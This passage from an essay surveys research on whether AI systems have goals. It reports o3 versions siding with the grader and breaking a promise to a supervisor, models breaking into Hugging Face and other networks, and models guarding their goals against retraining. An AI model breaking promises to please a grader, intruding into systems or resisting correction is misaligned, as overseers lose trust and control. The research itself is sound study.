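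This result assumes that reward-seeking starts out somewhat better at earning reward and carries over at least as well as local skills do. Readers of the post doubted both assumptions. One pointed out that reward-seeking could depend on local skill. Even if a model can recognize that a correct answer to a chemistry question will earn reward, it still needs some chemistry to produce that answer, and it may be easier just to learn more chemistry. The same reader noted that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. So varied training might produce general abilities without a general goal.

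Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team has checked the framework against several training set-ups. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests.

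Even if varied training does favour a single goal, it may not be the one that people fear most. Redwood Research notes that a schemer needs the extra reasoning that it should seek reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If the model never has to use that reasoning in training, the reasoning might disappear, leaving a model that simply seeks reward.

### Siding with the grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks reward and a model that follows its developers' intentions will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer another.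 They trained one copy of the model being tested on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In other versions, the grader disagreed with OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified each one on short programming tasks.

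They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. How they chose between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

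| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the earlier version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the later version's odds by about 68.

This is some of the best evidence that training can make a model's wants more unified. A model's responses to the three matters of style were quite strongly correlated, and the same sensitivity to the grader appeared when honesty was at stake. There is also evidence of an inner state behind such behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. No one showed a comparable effect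 for the map and plan inside the maze-solving model.

But Højmark and colleagues tested o3 only on coding and closely related tasks, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. They treat reward-seeking as something a model does on a given range of tasks, and suggest that the same model might reason about graders when programming but try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation. Their method also cannot show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

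This kind of unity may not make a system's behavior easy to predict. A man who does everything for money has a single motive, but we cannot predict much about his working day until we know who is paying him. Likewise, a reward-seeker will be honest for one grader and break promises for another. Højmark and colleagues point out that its aim is undefined where there is no grader, so the unity might disappear in the situations where people can't supervise the system.

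The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This might be because of the amount or kind of training Olmo had, or how aware it was of being graded.

Meinke (2026), one of Højmark's co-authors, says in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that models have become "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and distinguishes this from reward-hacking, which is doing something unintended that earns a high reward. A program that learned to spin a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its developers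 hoped.

Meinke illustrates the danger with an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke infers that the models were pursuing a high score. That is plausible, but a model merely determined to finish its task could have done the same. Anthropic attributed its own models' break-ins to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence.

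### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Some researchers expect systems to become less unified as they become more capable. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which holds that the more intelligent an entity is, the less well a single goal describes its behaviour. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, tested a version of the theory on the errors of language models.

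They distinguished two sorts of error. If all an archer's arrows land a foot to the left of the bullseye, her errors are due to bias. If the arrows scatter evenly around it, they are due to variance. The researchers usually had a model attempt each question at least 30 times, and used the formulas:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction. Because error-incoherence is the proportion of total error that comes from variance, it can rise while a model improves. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.30 to 0.08, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

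The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to questions about AI safety. In all these settings, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Errors were clearly less consistent in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although about as many attempts succeeded in each. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model often reasons for an unusually long time because it is having trouble on that attempt, and the length itself doesn't cause the inconsistent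 errors.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

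Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. In the example above, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.08 to 0.02 and error-incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. But once an agent has deleted a file or sent an email, it can't average that action with other attempts.

Hägele and colleagues expect these problems to persist partly because only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to pursuing one fixed objective. This counting argument has the same weakness as the one for schemers, since training doesn't pick systems at random. However, they claim only that unity will take considerable effort, and developers are making that effort.

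The models in the study also date from 2025. The Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 kept working on a single exercise for many hours, so the study's trends may not hold for them.

### Whether errors reveal goals

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, and variance as a sign that the model has no stable goal. Neither interpretation is reliable on tasks with a set answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry. An archer whose arrows scatter evenly around the bullseye is most likely aiming at it, so the scatter reflects her lack of skill and isn't evidence that she has no goal.

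When a model repairs software, each test of its code either passes or fails. If a test passes in 60 per cent of attempts, the squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Error-incoherence, which is variance as a share of the two combined, is therefore 60 per cent. If the model improves until the test passes 90 per cent of the time, error-incoherence rises to 90 per cent. For a single test it always equals the pass rate, so it can rise just because the model has become more reliable.

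With several tests, error-incoherence captures something that the average result does not. A model that always passes one test and always fails another has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time has the same average result but an error-incoherence of 50 per cent. This is why comparing long and short attempts is informative. But error-incoherence measures only whether a model fails the same tests each time, and a model that strongly wants to pass every test could fail either the same tests or different ones.

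The safety questions bear more directly on goals. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. A model with a settled wish to survive might have answered more consistently, although models' self-reports are weak evidence of what they will do. For the open-ended questions, Hägele and colleagues measured how much numerical representations of the answers' text differed, and these can differ even when two answers express much the same attitude.

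Hägele and colleagues recognise that bias can also come from a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. They think their tasks involved little of this bias. Where there is more, they worry that it could come to dominate as models get better at meeting the objective and their other errors shrink.

The broken promises look like a case of this. When the later o3 believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it kept its promise 13 per cent of the time. If keeping the promise is the target and all these attempts count as attempts at one task, the squared bias is 0.87², or about 0.76, and the variance is 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.11, so error-incoherence is only 13 per cent. This failure was highly consistent by the same measure that makes models look incoherent on difficult questions.

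The two studies are therefore compatible. Repairing unfamiliar software is hard, and a model can fail at it in many ways, whatever it wants. Keeping a promise takes very little ability, so when a model consistently breaks one, we have more reason to think it wants something else.

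## Describing an AI system's goals without asking whether it wants things

Someone about to leave an AI agent running over a weekend may care less about whether it wants anything than about what it will do if a password fails or a colleague tries to stop it. They can ask about several properties separately:

- how far ahead it plans
- how hard it tries to get past obstacles
- whether it makes the same choices in different contexts
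- whether it represents the outcome it pursues, and would change course if that outcome lost its value
- whether it protects its goals from change

Researchers call this kind of description a profile. It leaves open whether having the properties counts as wanting. A chess engine plans well but does nothing to protect its goal, so at least these two properties can occur separately.

### Existing profiles and typologies

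Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how much a system does without direction from people, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing and ordering many subgoals, and at the top of the scale the system generates its own goals. Efficacy depends on how much the system can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people who carry out its suggestions, or directly on physical objects.

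AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only the game. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and efficacy but 2 for generality, because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, gets 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality when it can use tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same network can have very different profiles depending on the tools and software around it. A 2026 version of their paper, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, keeps the same four dimensions.

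These ratings measure how complicated a goal a system can handle, but not how firmly it holds one. An agent that gives up when it lacks a password and an agent that steals one could get the same four ratings. The efficacy scale also has no good place for another company's computer network, such as the ones Anthropic's models broke into. A network is neither a simulation nor a physical object, and an agent can damage it without any person's help.

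Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, come closer to covering the missing properties. Their three dimensions are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences from task to task), independent operation and goal persistence. They propose using probes to measure each dimension from a network's internal activity, then adjusting that activity until the measurement reaches a chosen level. An agent that helps run a power grid, for example, could have high persistence but low rigidity and independence. The proposal still needs testing. It has no dimension for planning, and Boddy and Joseph treat goal-guarding, an AI's protection of its own goals, as a harm to prevent rather than a property to rate.

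Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* includes planning in its account of agency, along with autonomy, efficacy, goal-directedness and intentionality (acting for reasons that the system can reflect on). At its lowest level, goal-directedness is seeking out some state in many situations and maintaining it despite disturbances, as bacteria do. At its highest level, it is choosing actions by the value of the outcomes they would bring about. Putting these on one scale is questionable, because a system could represent an outcome but give up easily, or persist out of habit, like a rat that keeps pressing its lever.

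In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) classifies agency by type rather than degree. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. An adult who signs a contract is a legal, individual, human agent, and a corporation is a legal, collective, non-human one. An AI system that could itself bear legal duties would be a legal, individual, non-human agent, a type Fourie calls controversial. These categories could help lawyers decide who should answer for harm an AI causes when nobody told it to. But they leave out all five properties listed above, so a chat model and an agent that runs for days would fall into the same category.

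### Four systems compared

Here are rough entries for four systems. The last two columns describe typical recent systems built on language models.

| Property | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chat model | Agent that runs for days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | No | Many moves, within one game | Can write long plans, but carries out only its reply | Over many hours of work |
| Persists against obstacles | Only by switching the heater on or off | Against any legal move | Little, because it stops after each reply | For hours, by trying new routes |
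| Makes stable choices | Yes, at a given setting | Yes, within chess | In broad outline, but details change with the task | Mostly, within a task; unclear between tasks |
| Represents the outcome | Only as a set temperature | Yes, by scoring future positions | Partly | Partly, and its instructions also state the task |
| Protects its goal | No | No | Sometimes, in staged tests | Sometimes, in staged tests |

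Dung's account implies that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The chess engine therefore ranks above the thermostat. But we can't rank the engine against the chat model, because the engine persists more and the chat model sometimes protects its goal.

The last two columns may describe the same network, because the software around a chat model can make it more persistent without further training.

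### Harms and tests

Long-range planning matters most for the fear that an AI could gradually accumulate power. Dung argues that a system that can't carry out long plans poses little risk of this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring planning by the length of the tasks a system can complete, relative to the time people need for them. But a system might finish a long task by working one step at a time. A better test would change something that matters only at the end. For example, experimenters could tell an agent on Monday that its budget will run out on Thursday, and see whether its work that day changes.

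Persistence has more to do with recklessness, the fault that Anthropic found in its own models. A high persistence score isn't necessarily bad, because most users want an agent to find another way when a tool breaks. The test should therefore include different kinds of obstacle, such as a broken tool, a rule against using certain files and a request to stop. It would be worrying if an agent tried to get around the rule and the request as it would a broken tool.

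If a system's choices change with the context, a safety test in one setting tells us little about what it will do in another. Repeating a test does not rule this out. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that models answered repeated questionnaires consistently enough to be identified by their answers, but that their profiles were also associated with the language of the questions. Researchers can also give an agent a goal and then pressure it to do something else. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation, and most of the leading models kept to the goal under standard forms of pressure. This persistence is good if the goal is harmless, but the same paper warns that agents' inability to pursue goals steadfastly over long periods currently limits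 the risk from deception and manipulation.

A system that represents an outcome can find ways to reach it that nobody foresaw, including harmful ones, whereas a habit tends to produce the same action again. To tell whether a system represents outcomes or acts out of habit, Dung suggests running the outcome devaluation test that psychologists use on rats, or examining the system's algorithm. Experimenters could tell an AI agent halfway through a task that nobody needs the result any more. If the agent carries on, it may be acting out of habit, though it may also have failed to process the message.

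If a system protects its goals, people might be unable to correct a mistake in what they trained it to do. An experimenter can test for this by telling a model that its developers are about to retrain it towards a different goal, and seeing whether it behaves differently to avoid the retraining. Boddy and Joseph cite research in which models protected their goals. A model that was very good at this might also hide it from the experimenter, which is one reason Boddy and Joseph would rather measure a model's internal activity than its answers.

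### Objections to replacing the word

These properties may be more connected than they look in the table. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) also recommend profiles, which cover seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning. But they say the seven form a connected "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. Even a system with low levels of these capacities can be effective. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle.

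Dung accepts that the other four dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness, but holds that they are otherwise conceptually independent. This means we can coherently describe them varying separately, but they may still be correlated in real systems, as height and weight are in people.

Some familiar arrangements divide agency up. *Decomposing Agency* gives the example of a doctor who treats a patient in a coma. The goal comes from the patient's wishes, while the doctor makes the plan. The post suggests that developers could build AI systems in a similar way, from separate parts for goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the means to act. It concedes that a strong general planner might be hard to build without also giving it some goals of its own.

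Researchers could investigate whether these properties go together by profiling many systems. If persistence and goal protection had a correlation of 0.9, either would account for 81 per cent of the variation in the other, and one score would do nearly as well as two. With a correlation of 0.3, either would account for only 9 per cent. There is little evidence so far, but *Inherited Goal Drift* reports that how well a model follows the order of priority among its instructions poorly predicts whether it keeps to its goal. Even if the properties do go together, researchers could discover this only by measuring them separately.

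Another objection is that "want" is short and works well. If a colleague says that an agent wants to finish moving a database by Friday, we expect it to retry after errors, look for other routes and ask for any access it lacks. Five ratings would take longer to read and would leave out the database. This seems to me a decisive reason not to drop the word altogether, because a profile predicts very little unless we also know the goal. But the ratings might show what the agent would do if someone cancelled the job, which the colleague's remark doesn't.

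Some evidence suggests that the extra detail helps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that researchers could predict a model's performance better from its capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do) than from its capabilities alone. Romero, Li and colleagues explain in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) that one useful propensity was answering without the necessary information. It helped predict performance on tests in which the passage didn't contain the answers to half the questions. However, nobody compared these predictions with ones based on a plain statement of what the model was trying to do.

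Adding more propensities to a profile does not always improve it. Romero and colleagues offer 28, most of them from research on people. These include both a need for power and a tendency to value power. Psychologists distinguish the two in humans, but Romero and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the distinction holds for AI. To check their 8,376 test questions, they had a second language model judge which levels of a propensity each question was meant to separate. Its answer matched the intended range exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. These results are some reason not to read much into small differences between two systems' ratings.

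Rules and decisions also need thresholds, since a regulator has to either permit a system or not. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the Act's code of practice warn that this threshold may soon stop working as intended. But a threshold can apply to a property that comes in degrees. Drink-driving laws limit the alcohol in a driver's blood, even though drunkenness doesn't begin exactly at the limit. Boddy and Joseph similarly propose legal ceilings on agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system with an autonomy of 1, while one with an autonomy of 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it.

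Limiting each behavior separately can still allow a dangerous combination. Suppose a serious accident happens when, and only when, an agent finds a gap in its restrictions, misreads the evidence that it is doing harm, and ignores a request to stop. Each of these happens in one run out of ten. If they are independent, the accident happens in one run out of a thousand, but if they always occur together, it happens in one run out of ten. The three separate rates are the same in both cases, so testers have to look for the combination.

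The combination may also include things that are not goals. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code lists capabilities, such as an ability to evade human oversight, separately from propensities, such as lawlessness. A model with both would be much more worrying than a model with only one. An agent's usual behavior can also be misleading. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* compares some agents to an employee who has full administrator access but uses it only for everyday tasks. A profile of an agent should therefore list what it can access as well as how it normally behaves.

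### Satisfied desires and well-being

Some philosophers hold that a life goes well to the extent that the desires in it are satisfied. They can use a profile to see what they would have to count as a desire, but not to determine whether an AI's life could go well. If representing an outcome and pursuing it were enough for desire, a chess engine would be better off every time it won, which few people would accept. Heathwood's narrower sense of desire requires genuine attraction, which none of the five properties measures.

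Dung discusses the related question of whether a system matters morally for its own sake. A system that prefers nothing has no interests based on agency, but having preferences may not be enough for it to matter morally. On one view Dung considers, a system's interests matter if it can reflect on and endorse them. Long-range planning would then affect which interests it has, because switching off a system with long-term goals would frustrate those goals. If a model's preferences change from one session to the next, it is also unclear whether satisfying them would benefit one lasting individual or many brief ones.
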